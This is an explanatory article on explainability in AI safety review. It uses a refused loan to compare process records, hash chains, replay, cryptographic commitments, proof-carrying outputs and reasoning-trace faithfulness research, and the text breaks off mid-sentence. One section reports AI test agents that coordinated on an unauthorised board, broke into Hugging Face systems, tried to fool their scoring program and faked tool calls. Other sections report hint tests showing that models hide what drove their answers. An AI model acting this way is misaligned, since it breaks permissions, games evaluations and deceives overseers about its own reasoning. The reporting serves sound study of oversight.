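# Explainability as a requirement in AI safety review: process records, model internals and transparency duties

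## What a safety review wants explained

Explainability is the extent to which people can account for what an AI system produces in terms that others understand. The question rarely arose with older decision software, because programmers had written the rules and could read them. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from data, and nobody can simply look up the rules of the largest ones, the language models behind chatbots and software agents. Lawmakers, bank supervisors and safety researchers have responded by asking for explanations, but they do not all mean the same thing by the word. Some want the developer to open the model to inspection, while others would accept a good record of the steps the system took and let the developer keep the rest secret.

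The demand for explainability tends to come up in a safety review, which is any structured check of whether an AI system is safe enough to train, release or keep in use. The developer, an outside evaluator or a public authority can carry out the review.

### A refused loan

A lender might handle personal loan applications with a system built on a language model, a program that reads text and continues it piece by piece. The model reads an applicant's form, looks up her credit file, applies the lender's written criteria and refuses the loan. It also drafts her letter, which gives her existing debts as the reason. No member of staff looks at the case.

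The model's weights are numbers set during training and fixed afterwards. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for bank and insurance supervisors, cites the 175 billion weights in OpenAI's GPT-3 to show how far such models are beyond what a supervisor could follow by hand. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the input text, afresh for every application. Weights, activations and the code that runs them make up the model's internals. The computation ends in a probability for each possible next piece of text, and a random draw picks among the likely ones, so the same application can get a different answer on a second try.

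Whoever runs the model could print out all these numbers, and the printout would be a complete and exact account of how the refusal came about, but hardly anyone could use it. In a traditional credit scorecard, each weight belongs to a named item, such as the points deducted for a missed payment, so reading the weights amounts to reading the policy. A language model has no weight labelled "debt". KWM's *Risks of Gen AI*, a law firm's briefing, says that a person who traced the calculation back would find a long list of numbers with no clear intuitive meaning. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that even when anyone can download a model's weights, its future behaviour and its limits remain hard to assess.

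### Three questions about one refusal

A reviewer who wants the refusal explained may have any of these in mind:

- What steps did the system take?
- Why did this input lead to this output?
- What would the system do on other inputs?

In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, issued a framework that raises all three (OCC, 2026). It guides examiners on generative and agentic AI (systems that write text, and systems that act on their own), including their use in credit decisions. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), part of the US banking agencies' April revision of their guidance on the models banks use, had left these systems out of scope as too novel. The framework does not bind banks, but it gives a fair picture of what a supervisor might ask the lender.

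Suppose the lender's record of the steps contains the application, the model version, the credit file as it arrived, the criteria in force that day and the refusal. A reviewer can then confirm that the system fetched the right woman's file and used current criteria. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* describes roughly this kind of check, reporting that the OCC's examiners consider whether a bank keeps records sufficient to reconstruct significant AI actions. But the record doesn't explain the refusal. The model may have weighed her debts correctly, mistaken a repaid loan for a live one, or reacted to her postcode, and the stored entries could look the same in each case because the model made the judgement within a single step. If the lender had instead used ordinary software to divide debt by income and refuse everyone above a limit, the record would have contained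 the reason.

Suppose the reviewer knows for certain that the applicant's debts caused the refusal. That is enough for the applicant, who can dispute the figure or pay some of it down. US lenders must give such reasons in an adverse action notice, and according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), the OCC framework scores a system's explainability by whether a bank can trace an output to a rationale good enough for that notice. But the reviewer can't tell from the reason for one refusal whether the next applicant, with the same debts and a foreign surname, would be treated the same way, or whether someone could get a loan by hiding an instruction to approve it in an uploaded payslip.

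The lender has to test the system to find that out. It might run fifty thousand invented applications and find that refusals rise with debt but do not vary with surname or postcode. That would be good evidence of how the system generally behaves, but it would reveal almost nothing about the woman's case, which may be one of the errors. Nor would it show whether the system had pulled a stranger's credit file when it assessed her. Test results also go out of date. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) highlights the framework's warning that validating a system at a single point in time may not be enough if its outputs vary between runs, or if a model update, a new prompt or a supplier's change alters its behaviour.

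Specialists use the terms local and global for part of this difference. A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly care about global explanations, while individual customers, especially in credit decisions, mostly care about local ones. So a loan applicant and a regulator can both demand "an explanation" from the lender, but an explanation that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

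### Explanation, interpretability, transparency, auditability

Writers use "explainability" and "interpretability" inconsistently. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use explainability for why a model produced an output and interpretability for how its inner workings arrived there. They add that NIST, the US standards body, reverses the two terms. Much of the research literature treats them as synonyms. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues' usage is more convenient for safety review. An explanation is then an account of an output that a person can understand, and a model is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand its workings. A short decision tree is interpretable, and its workings already explain each output. For a language model, someone has to construct the explanation, and it may be wrong.

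Transparency, auditability and explainability are different properties. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines transparency as the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and use. A system is auditable if it and the processes around it can be evaluated systematically and independently against standards fixed beforehand, whether or not it is transparent or explainable. The lender could be very transparent, publishing its criteria, test results and model weights, and still nobody might be able to say why the model refused this applicant. The system could be auditable even if the lender published nothing, provided it kept its records in order and gave an auditor access.

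Verma and colleagues do not fully separate the terms, since they also count the opacity of complex models among the main technical barriers to auditing. The two claims are compatible because whether opacity prevents an audit depends on what the standard requires. An auditor can check documentation, data handling and error rates without understanding any single refusal. But if the standard requires a reason for each refusal, the auditor of an opaque model is as unable to find that reason as the applicant is.

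How much can go under the name of explanation is clear from the guidance of the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types, here with what each would give the refused applicant:

| Type | What it covers | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | The reasons for the decision, in accessible terms | Which facts about her led to the refusal |
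| Responsibility | Who develops and runs the system, and whom to ask for human review | The team that will reconsider her case |
| Data | What data went into the decision, and how | Her form and her credit file, with their sources |
| Fairness | Steps against bias, and whether she received equitable treatment | Whether similar applicants got the same answer |
| Safety and performance | Accuracy, reliability, security, robustness | How often the system wrongly refuses |
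| Impact | Effects on the individual and on society | What the refusal means for her |

Each type of explanation can be process-based, showing that the organisation governed the design and use of its system well, or outcome-based, clarifying a particular decision. A lender could produce excellent process-based explanations of all six types and still leave an applicant with no idea why it turned her down.

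The data explanation mostly covers the steps taken, while the fairness explanation and the safety and performance explanation concern what happens on other inputs. The responsibility and impact explanations answer none of the three questions, though they are useful to someone who wants to complain. Only the rationale explanation addresses why, and the ICO's standard for it is high. It expects an account of how the model's variables and rules turn inputs into outputs, which is easy to give for a scorecard but which nobody can read directly from a language model.

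The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* defines a black box as a system that people cannot see into or cannot understand, and it counts neural networks, which include language models, as black boxes. It says organisations should use one only after thinking thoroughly about the risks, and only with supplementary tools that explain the system well enough for the purpose. For credit and loan decisions, it says the sector's standards of justification largely require fully transparent systems. On that view, a lender that uses a black box for these decisions has made a doubtful choice of system, regardless of whom it refuses.

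### Convincing and correct

An explanation can satisfy its reader and still be false. In the standard terms, from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an explanation is plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process that produced the output. A lender's letter might blame a loan refusal on the applicant's debts. This is plausible, since lenders do refuse people over debts, but it is unfaithful if the model in fact reacted to her postcode. She may then spend a year paying down her loans and be refused again, and the lender may never notice that it discriminates by neighbourhood.

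Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when it has legal consequences. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes that explanation for the model's reasoning. Without an explanation, the judge would at least know that the reasoning was missing. KWM's briefing warns that language models can give accounts of their own decisions that do not match how they reached them, and that a company that passes such an account on to a customer may be engaging in misleading conduct under Australian consumer law.

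Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking experienced people to judge explanations cannot reveal which ones are unfaithful. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so their judgement measures plausibility. Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

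They still see a use for faithfulness as a standard. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a perfectly faithful one will probably never be found, and it makes more sense to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. This suits a reviewer, who already has to decide how much error to tolerate, but it means that the question "is this system explainable?" seldom has a yes-or-no answer.

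### Who is asking

Which of the three questions matters most depends on where the review takes place. In a pre-release evaluation, the developer's staff or outside testers examine a system before anyone relies on it. There is no applicant yet, and the reviewers need to know how the system will behave on inputs it has not met, including hostile ones. Verma and colleagues point out that outsiders put little trust in a company's internal audits, partly because companies rarely share the results. They also note that if an external audit comes only after deployment, harm may spread before anyone corrects it.

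A conformity assessment is a check that a product meets the legal requirements for sale. The EU's AI Act requires one for systems it classes as high-risk. An independent organisation called a notified body carries it out in some cases, such as biometric systems. The assessor reviews technical documentation, risk management and test results, and wants an account of the system in general.

Bank supervisors review an AI system for as long as it runs, and examiners want to know whether the bank understands and controls it. The Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, says that US regulators are asking banks whether they can clearly track and audit the decisions of AI agents. Many banks get their models from a supplier and know little about them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a UK survey in which half the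 respondents only partially understood the AI they used, because third parties had built it. Supervisors differ on whether this is acceptable. The United Arab Emirates' central bank treats a purchased model that the firm does not fully understand as unfit for purpose, whereas Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validation may have to rest on the best information available.

An incident investigation starts from a known failure and tends to need all three answers in turn. If the lender discovers that its system has been counting repaid loans as live debts, someone must reconstruct what happened in the known cases, find the cause, and then work out who else it affected. According to Legal 500, the OCC framework calls for a similar process after an AI "misfire", in which banks may identify everyone affected, assess the harm to each, and have someone independent verify that the remedy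 is complete.

The reviewer cannot count on seeing the model's internals in any of these settings. The lender may not have them, the developer may refuse to hand them over, and a reviewer who did get them might not be able to read them. Keeping them secret does not weaken the review unless the reviewer needs them, in which case a rule that accepts a record of steps as an explanation requires less than it appears to. We therefore need to decide which of the three questions a reviewer can answer without access to the internals: what steps the system took, why this input led to this output, and what it would do on other inputs.

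## What a record of an AI system's steps can show

A process record is a stored account of the steps behind one output. It covers the input, the model version, the documents the system retrieved, the other programs it called, any human approval, and the result. The software around the model writes most of these entries as the system runs, so they do not depend on the model's description of itself. Verma and colleagues call the combination of documented procedures and access to system logs "reviewability". The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems.

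### The refusal, entry by entry

For the applicant whom the lender's system turned down, a full record might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| 1. Input | Her application form, received at 09:14:02: $12,000 over four years, stated income $52,000 |
| 2. Model version | The supplier's name for the model, its version number and its settings |
| 3. Instructions | The full prompt, including version 7 of the lending criteria |
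| 4. Credit file | A complete copy as it arrived from the credit bureau: three open loans, $31,000 in total |
| 5. Tool call | The model's request to a calculator, 31,000 ÷ 52,000, and the answer, 0.60 |
| 6. Human approval | None; a reference to the lender's policy allowing automatic refusals |
| 7. Output | "Refuse", and the text of her letter, at 09:14:11 |

Entry 4 has to be a copy rather than a link, because the bureau may later correct its file, and a link would then lead the reviewer to a version that the model never received. Entry 2 is weaker evidence if a supplier runs the model, because the lender can record only the version number the supplier gives it.

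Entry 5 is the most likely to mislead, because it can make the debt-to-income ratio look like the reason for the refusal. The record shows that the model requested the ratio, received 0.60 and then refused the applicant. If the criteria tell the model to weigh debt "together with the applicant's circumstances", nothing in the record shows how much the ratio counted, or whether the model would also have refused her at 0.30. Many systems also store the reasoning trace, the text a model writes before its answer. The trace is good evidence that the model wrote those words, but it doesn't settle whether they explain the answer.

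*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how software agents fail, separates poor records from opaque reasoning. It lists audit trails too poor for a forensic review as a governance failure, and a loan decision that nobody can audit as an example of opaque reasoning. A lender can fix a poor audit trail by logging more, but that does not make the model's judgement less opaque.

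### Making changes visible

A record on the lender's own computers is worth little in a dispute if the lender can quietly edit it. The usual remedy is a hash chain. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 64 characters. The same data always give the same string, the smallest change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two sets of data with the same string. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

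h_i = H(h_(i−1), r_i)

Here r_i is the text of entry i, and h_0 is an agreed starting value. Suppose a manager learns that the lender had withdrawn version 7 of the criteria the day before the refusal, and changes entry 3 to read "version 8". This changes h_3, which covers entry 3. Because each later hash covers the one before it, h_4 through h_7 also change, even though entries 4 through 7 are the same. An auditor who holds the original h_7 can detect the alteration by recomputing the chain from the entries and comparing the final hashes.

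The auditor needs a copy of h_7 that the manager can't alter, because a manager who controls the whole file can change entry 3, recompute every later hash almost instantly and produce a consistent chain. He could also delete the last few entries, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain. The lender can rule out both by printing h_7 on the applicant's letter, or by sending a regulator one hash each evening that covers all of that day's decisions.

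A digital signature adds evidence of who produced the record only if the reader already knows the signer's key. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), a draft technical specification, notes that a key included in the receipt itself establishes the receipt's integrity but not the issuer's identity. A forger could sign a false receipt and enclose his own key. Such drafts have no formal standing yet, but some already address regulatory requirements. Gomes Marques (2026), in *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents*, matches the fields of a signed receipt to particular articles of the AI Act and to several American rules.

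None of this helps with an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If the bureau sent a stranger's credit file, entry 4 accurately copies the wrong file. If the supplier switched to a newer model without changing the version number, entry 2 is wrong, and the chain protects it like any other entry. The chain also doesn't reveal steps that the software never logged.

### Running the decision again

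A reviewer who doubts the record can try to replay the decision by running the same model again on the recorded inputs. Getting the same decision is good evidence that the record is right and complete. Replay can also expose some entries that were false from the start, because a wrong version number or a missing instruction will often lead to a different answer.

Rerunning a system from a correct record can also produce a different answer, most obviously because the model chooses its words partly at random. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, gives the standard fix. The software calculates its random choices from one small number, called the seed, and stores it. Anyone with the seed can then reproduce every choice.

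Fixing the random seed does not always make a language model's output reproducible. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digit. In the usual format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A large model does billions of additions for each piece of text, and a server may group them differently depending on how many other requests it is handling. This usually does not change the text. But when two continuations are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards.

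The system's environment can also change. The supplier may have retired the model, or the system may fetch today's credit file when it should read the stored one. Kroll and colleagues note that an analyst could capture the whole environment in which a program ran, but call this unwieldy.

When a replay doesn't match the record, the reviewer can't tell at once whether the record is wrong or the system's output varies between runs. She can rerun the loan application a hundred times to find out how much it varies. If the model refuses the loan 98 times, chance had little to do with the outcome, but if it refuses only three times, the applicant was unlucky and the lender would struggle to defend the decision.

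Randomness can also help a dishonest lender hide a rigged decision. Kroll and colleagues observe that if a decision depends on a random value, a reviewer has to accept any outcome that some possible value would produce, however improbable. A lender that wanted to reject a particular applicant could rerun her application until the model rejected it, then keep only the record of that run. They therefore want the random seed to come from sources that no interested party controls. A lender might combine a public random number from a third party, a secret number it fixed in advance, and an applicant identifier it cannot alter.

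Even a perfect replay leaves the question of why the model refused. It repeats the same unreadable computation and arrives at the same refusal.

### What the records showed after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, working for the AI evaluation organisation METR, study the records at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. The agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI must exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. Some tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for ways to fool the program that scored them.

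The investigators' main materials were about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of a message board that the agents had set up without permission. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and reasoning trace, and the copy of the board contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

These records showed a great deal about which agents did what. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, yet about 1,200 of them had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators could identify the agent that posted the first message and trace assignments from one agent to the next. They found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point taken on work that went back to a single coordinator. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

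The investigators also compared the two sets of records to estimate what was missing. They drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. Most transcripts had small gaps, partly because resets of the agents' working environment had wiped recent history. Individual actions had no recorded times, so the investigators reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact ones that OpenAI retrieved.

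The transcripts also contained entries that were false when written, which a hash chain would not have detected. Many agents wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check for cheating, and some found ways to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The investigators found clear evidence of these faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the fakes they found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

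In another case, a hash chain might have helped. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board, agents had obtained administrator rights over machines that ran it. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the board in any way that mattered, but they can't rule it out. If someone had stored a hash of the board every hour where the agents couldn't reach it, the investigators could have checked for changes.

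#### From steps to motives

The investigators concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to understand how the scoring program worked, and less to steal answers. This is a different kind of inference from the head count because it concerns motives. They had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons each expressed. It tagged 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or other agents' transcripts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. It labelled the scoring program as the main motive for around 60% of the agents and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues consider these two motives often ambiguous, and they did not have time to check the tags carefully.

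The tags are right only if the agents' written reasoning reflects what drove them and Sol read it correctly. There is some reason to doubt Sol's reading, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on it, and Wijk and colleagues found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They relied on it anyway because many of the transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, far more than three people could read in six days. A lender with a million stored loan decisions would have a milder version of this problem, since it would probably also need software to read them.

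Replaying the agents might have shown how they would have behaved in other circumstances, but OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the internal research model behind roughly 95% of them after the incident. The investigation also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, which transcripts of the incident alone can't establish. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR treats this as a separate inquiry, which would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misconduct.

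### One rule for everyone, without publishing it

Records can do more when the lender has fixed its rule in advance. A refused applicant may wonder whether the lender applied its ordinary rule to her or singled her out. Publishing the rule would not fully reassure her, since she still couldn't tell whether the lender had used the published rule in her case, and it might help other applicants to game the system. Kroll and colleagues propose that the lender prove a property they call procedural regularity: that it made each decision under an announced set of rules, which it applied consistently. In this context, "announced" can mean that the lender has bound itself to the rules without showing them to anyone. They break the property down into four conditions:

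- The lender used the same rule for every decision.
- It fixed the rule completely, and recorded it reliably, before it knew who would apply.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random input.

The main tool is a cryptographic commitment, a short string that binds the lender to some data without revealing them. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a sealed envelope. If the commitment were a simple hash of the decision, an outsider could hash the words "approve" and "refuse" and see which one matched. The lender therefore mixes in a secret random value and keeps what it needs to open the commitment later. It can publish the commitment in a newspaper in January and open it for a court in June, and the court can check that the data have not changed.

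For each application, the lender makes commitment A to its rule, B to the applicant's data and C to the decision. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof that the rule in A, applied to the data in B, gives the decision in C. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. The applicant can check it without seeing the rule. If everyone who applied that month received the same A, the lender used one rule for all of them. If a regulator approved the rule behind A beforehand, the applicant also knows that the lender used the approved version. Kroll and colleagues note that election officials in America have sometimes run voting machines on updated software that nobody had certified, instead of the approved version.

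The same kind of proof can show that the rule has some properties, for example that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different. Cryptographers have since applied it to explanations. It can take a lot of computation, though, and Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are inefficient for some applications.

A lender can undermine a commitment by committing to nonsense or by losing the opening key on purpose. An authority will then know that the lender has misbehaved, but not what it was hiding. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the authority could punish the lender and assume the worst, as courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. Demanding the zero-knowledge proof at the time of the decision is better, because a lender that has committed to nonsense can't produce one.

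Procedural regularity does not make a rule good, as Kroll and colleagues make clear. A lender that refuses everyone from certain postcodes, without exception, satisfies all four conditions. Using a language model adds a further difficulty. The lender can easily commit to the weights and the prompt, and in principle it can prove that it used them for everyone. A refused applicant would then know that the same model had assessed every application, but not why it rejected hers.

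### Answers that come with a proof

A more recent proposal requires the AI system to prove that each answer satisfies a rule written by an outside party. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, call this proof-carrying output. A named authority publishes a condition φ(x, y), which takes the signed inputs x and the output y and returns 1 if the output complies and 0 if it doesn't. The system delivers its answer with a formal proof that the answer complies, and a separate program, the validator, checks the proof mechanically.

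Suppose the authority's rule is that a lender must refuse if debt divided by income exceeds 0.45 and must approve otherwise. An applicant with debts of $31,000 and an income of $52,000 has a ratio of 0.60, so "refuse" gives 1 and "approve" gives 0. A case this simple doesn't justify the effort of a formal proof. Proofs become useful when the rules are long and interact, because checking a finished proof is usually far easier than working out the answer.

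After the validator accepts the proof, the lender commits to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the validator's version and the time. It enters the commitment in a ledger that allows additions but no changes, and only then sends the letter. It reveals the proof if there is an audit. Avni and colleagues claim that this arrangement provides binding, hiding, temporal ordering and audit correctness, which together are meant to prevent the lender from later denying what it decided or on what basis. A lender that refused first and looked for a justification afterwards would have no ledger entry from before the refusal.

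Avni and colleagues demonstrate the idea by computing a tax, checking that an autonomous vehicle complies with its rules, and making recommendations transparent. Their implementations use Rocq, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions on measurements over time, such as a minimum distance that a car must keep throughout a journey. Generating such proofs reliably is a separate problem, for which they suggest that regulators publish small language models trained on examples of cases and proofs.

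They also limit the scope quite strictly. The rule must be one that a computer can always settle with a yes or no, which excludes much of what lenders and regulators care about, such as treating applicants "fairly". They name three matters that the framework does not address, and each of them comes up in the loan case:

- **Free prose.** The proof covers the word "refuse", but not the letter that explains it.
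- **Authenticity of the inputs.** If the applicant's payslip is forged, or the credit file belongs to someone else, the proof goes through regardless.
- **Correctness of the specification.** The limit of 0.45 may be unlawful, or the authority may have mistyped it.

The proof shows that the refusal follows from the applicant's figures under the published rule, but it doesn't show that the model refused her for that reason. The model may have reacted to her postcode and then found a valid proof. This hardly matters to her if the rule determines the answer, because any honest clerk with the same figures would have refused her too. It matters a good deal if the rule says only that a lender *may* refuse above 0.45, because approval would also comply. The proof then shows that the lender was free to refuse her, but not why it did.

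The lender's records can explain a decision if ordinary software makes it by applying a fixed limit and the model only reads the figures from the documents. If the model counted a repaid loan as live, a clerk could find the error by comparing the recorded figure with the credit file. But the lender would lose any benefit of having the model weigh circumstances that no rule mentions, which may have been why it bought a language model. Much of what these systems do, from drafting a letter to an agent's choice to join an attack, does not follow from any written rule, so even an excellent record of it can establish only what the system did.

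## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer

A lender that stores its model's reasoning traces has what looks very much like the missing reason. The trace for the refused applicant might read: "Three open loans, $31,000 in total. Debt is 60% of income. The criteria allow for circumstances, but she mentions none. Refuse." Both the applicant and a bank examiner could follow that. Because the model wrote the trace before deciding, the trace may also have shaped the decision, which a letter drafted afterwards can't have done.

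People make two claims about reasoning traces. The stronger claim is that a trace gives the cause of the answer, for example that a model refused an applicant because of what it wrote about her debts. The weaker claim is that a trace is a useful sign of what the model is doing or will do, even if it leaves a lot out. There is rather little evidence for the stronger claim and decent evidence for the weaker one, although the weaker one looks less secure than it did in 2025.

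### Where traces come from

Researchers first got written reasoning by asking ordinary chat models to think step by step, and the answers improved. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by about forty authors, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, points out that training had already pushed such models to make their outputs look helpful and harmless. The reasoning was one of those outputs, which is a reason to distrust it.

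Newer "reasoning models" learn to write traces through reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a trace and then an answer, a grader scores the answer, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes models that learn this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. In the simplest version, nobody scores the trace, so training changes it only where a different trace leads to better answers. Korbak and colleagues argue that such a trace can contain things the developer would penalise in an answer, such as an intention to cheat.

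The design of the models is another reason to take traces seriously. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which the computation for each piece of text passes once through a stack of layers, from bottom to top. To use a result from the top of the stack in a lower layer, the model has to output it as text and then take that text as input. Any calculation with enough consecutive steps must therefore pass through the trace. Korbak and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently hard tasks a transformer has to use its trace as working memory, and that people can by default understand what is written there. That people can understand it is an observation about present models, which produce ordinary language because they were trained on human text. Nothing in the design forces the words to keep their usual meanings.

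On easier tasks, a model may still write out its reasoning even though it doesn't need to do so to reach an answer. Refusing a loan is probably one of these tasks. Judging that debts of 60% of income are too high takes very few steps, so the model could arrive at "refuse" while reading the form and then write a justification.

### The hint test

In ordinary use nobody knows the true cause of an answer, so nobody can check whether the trace has named it. Researchers get around this by planting a cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the procedure:

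1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and note its answer, say B.
2. Pick one of the other options at random, say D, and ask again with a hint added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D.
3. Keep only the questions on which the answer moves to D.
4. Count how many of the traces for those questions mention the hint.

If the hint changes the model's answer on 200 questions and 50 of the traces mention the hint, the model scores 25%. The other 150 traces give some other reason for an answer the model would not have given without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava had the model always choose its most likely next word, so chance could not change an answer. A lender could run a version of this test by adding "branch manager expects to decline" to applications its system had approved, then reading the traces for those the system now refuses.

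The test of whether a model's written reasoning explains its answer goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), Turpin's group reordered the options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern even when it led to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their written reasoning, the models never mentioned the ordering and argued in detail for whichever option they had picked.

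Earlier studies tested chat models prompted to reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models by putting a suggested answer in the prompt. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In another 2025 study, Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, a chat model from the same company. Training in reasoning therefore seems to help. But DeepSeek-R1's score differed widely between the two studies, so a hint-test score depends heavily on the hints and can't serve as a general measure of a model's honesty about itself.

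All these models are old now. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that Anthropic's latest system cards, the safety documents released with new models, still consistently show unfaithful reasoning, though less of it in the more powerful models.

### The argument that a trace is not an explanation

Barez and colleagues build their argument on results of this kind. They start from a definition under which an explanation is faithful if it correctly describes the important causes of the output and how they fit together. They break this down into four conditions:

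- **Causal relevance.** Each step must make a difference. If the model would still refuse the applicant after someone changed "60% of income" to "6%", that step was decoration.
- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion must come from the stated reasoning and not from an ulterior motive.
- **Completeness.** The trace must disclose every critical cause, though it need not report every calculation.
- **Soundness.** The steps must follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or the law.

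The last condition, soundness, fits awkwardly, and Barez and colleagues' argument doesn't really need it. A model that reasons badly and reports that reasoning accurately would seem to be faithful. They partly concede this by saying that soundness isn't strictly required, but then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

The next premise is that traces often fail these conditions. Much of the evidence comes from the hint test, but there are other kinds. A model working out the perimeter of a triangle may write that the longest side is 16, use the correct value of 13 a few lines later, and get the right total without noting the correction. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different total. On hard competition problems, models have made nonsensical leaps and still produced the correct solution, which suggests that they used steps they did not write down.

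Barez and colleagues add a premise about the source of these failures, because better training would remove them if they were accidents. A transformer does many things in parallel, while a trace is a single line of argument and can follow at most one of them. The model may also have several routes to the same answer. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a trace on the square root of 144, the model still answered 12. This premise is less secure than the others because, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge, most of the evidence comes from small models.

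Finally, they argue that people rely on traces anyway. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort 1,000 recent papers on reasoning traces by how much each depended on the trace accurately describing the model's computation. In 217 of the papers, a central method or safety argument would fail if the trace were unfaithful. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers. In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few to conclude much about lending.

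Barez and colleagues conclude that a trace is not enough to explain an answer without further checks, which is a more modest claim than their title suggests. They recommend continuing to use traces for communication and monitoring.

One objection is that people also rationalise. A loan officer may sincerely cite an applicant's debts when he actually refused her because of her accent, and lenders accept his reasons anyway. Barez and colleagues reply that we can check a person's account against documents, that people don't normally undergo training that separates what they think from what they say, and that we may inspect a model's internals in ways that would be unacceptable with a person. The first reply is weaker for a lender with good records, which could also check the model's written reasoning against the credit file. But that check would show only whether the stated facts are true, not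 whether the decision was based on them.

### What the hint test leaves out

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* first circulated in July 2025, and Zaman and Srivastava had responded by December. They argue that a trace's failure to mention the hint doesn't necessarily make it unfaithful. Any readable account leaves something out, so a trace might be incomplete but still accurate in what it includes.

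They first reproduced the bad results. They tested three small open models on three sets of questions with three kinds of hint: the professor's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every combination, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test. They then ran other tests on the failed traces.

One of these tests replaces the whole trace with three dots. If the answer changes, the trace was contributing something, so it passes. In many of the settings, more than 20% of the failed traces passed this test, and in one setting up to 60% did. Another test alters the model's weights to make it unlearn a single step of the reasoning. For one model, Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces that this method can assess passed, but the standard is generous, because a trace passes if any one of its steps makes a difference. A trace can also pass the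 three-dots test even if its words do not describe how the model reached the answer. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler text helped models to solve problems, apparently by giving them more room to compute.

Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more chances to mention the hint. They drew 128 traces per question and calculated the probability that at least one of k traces would mention it:

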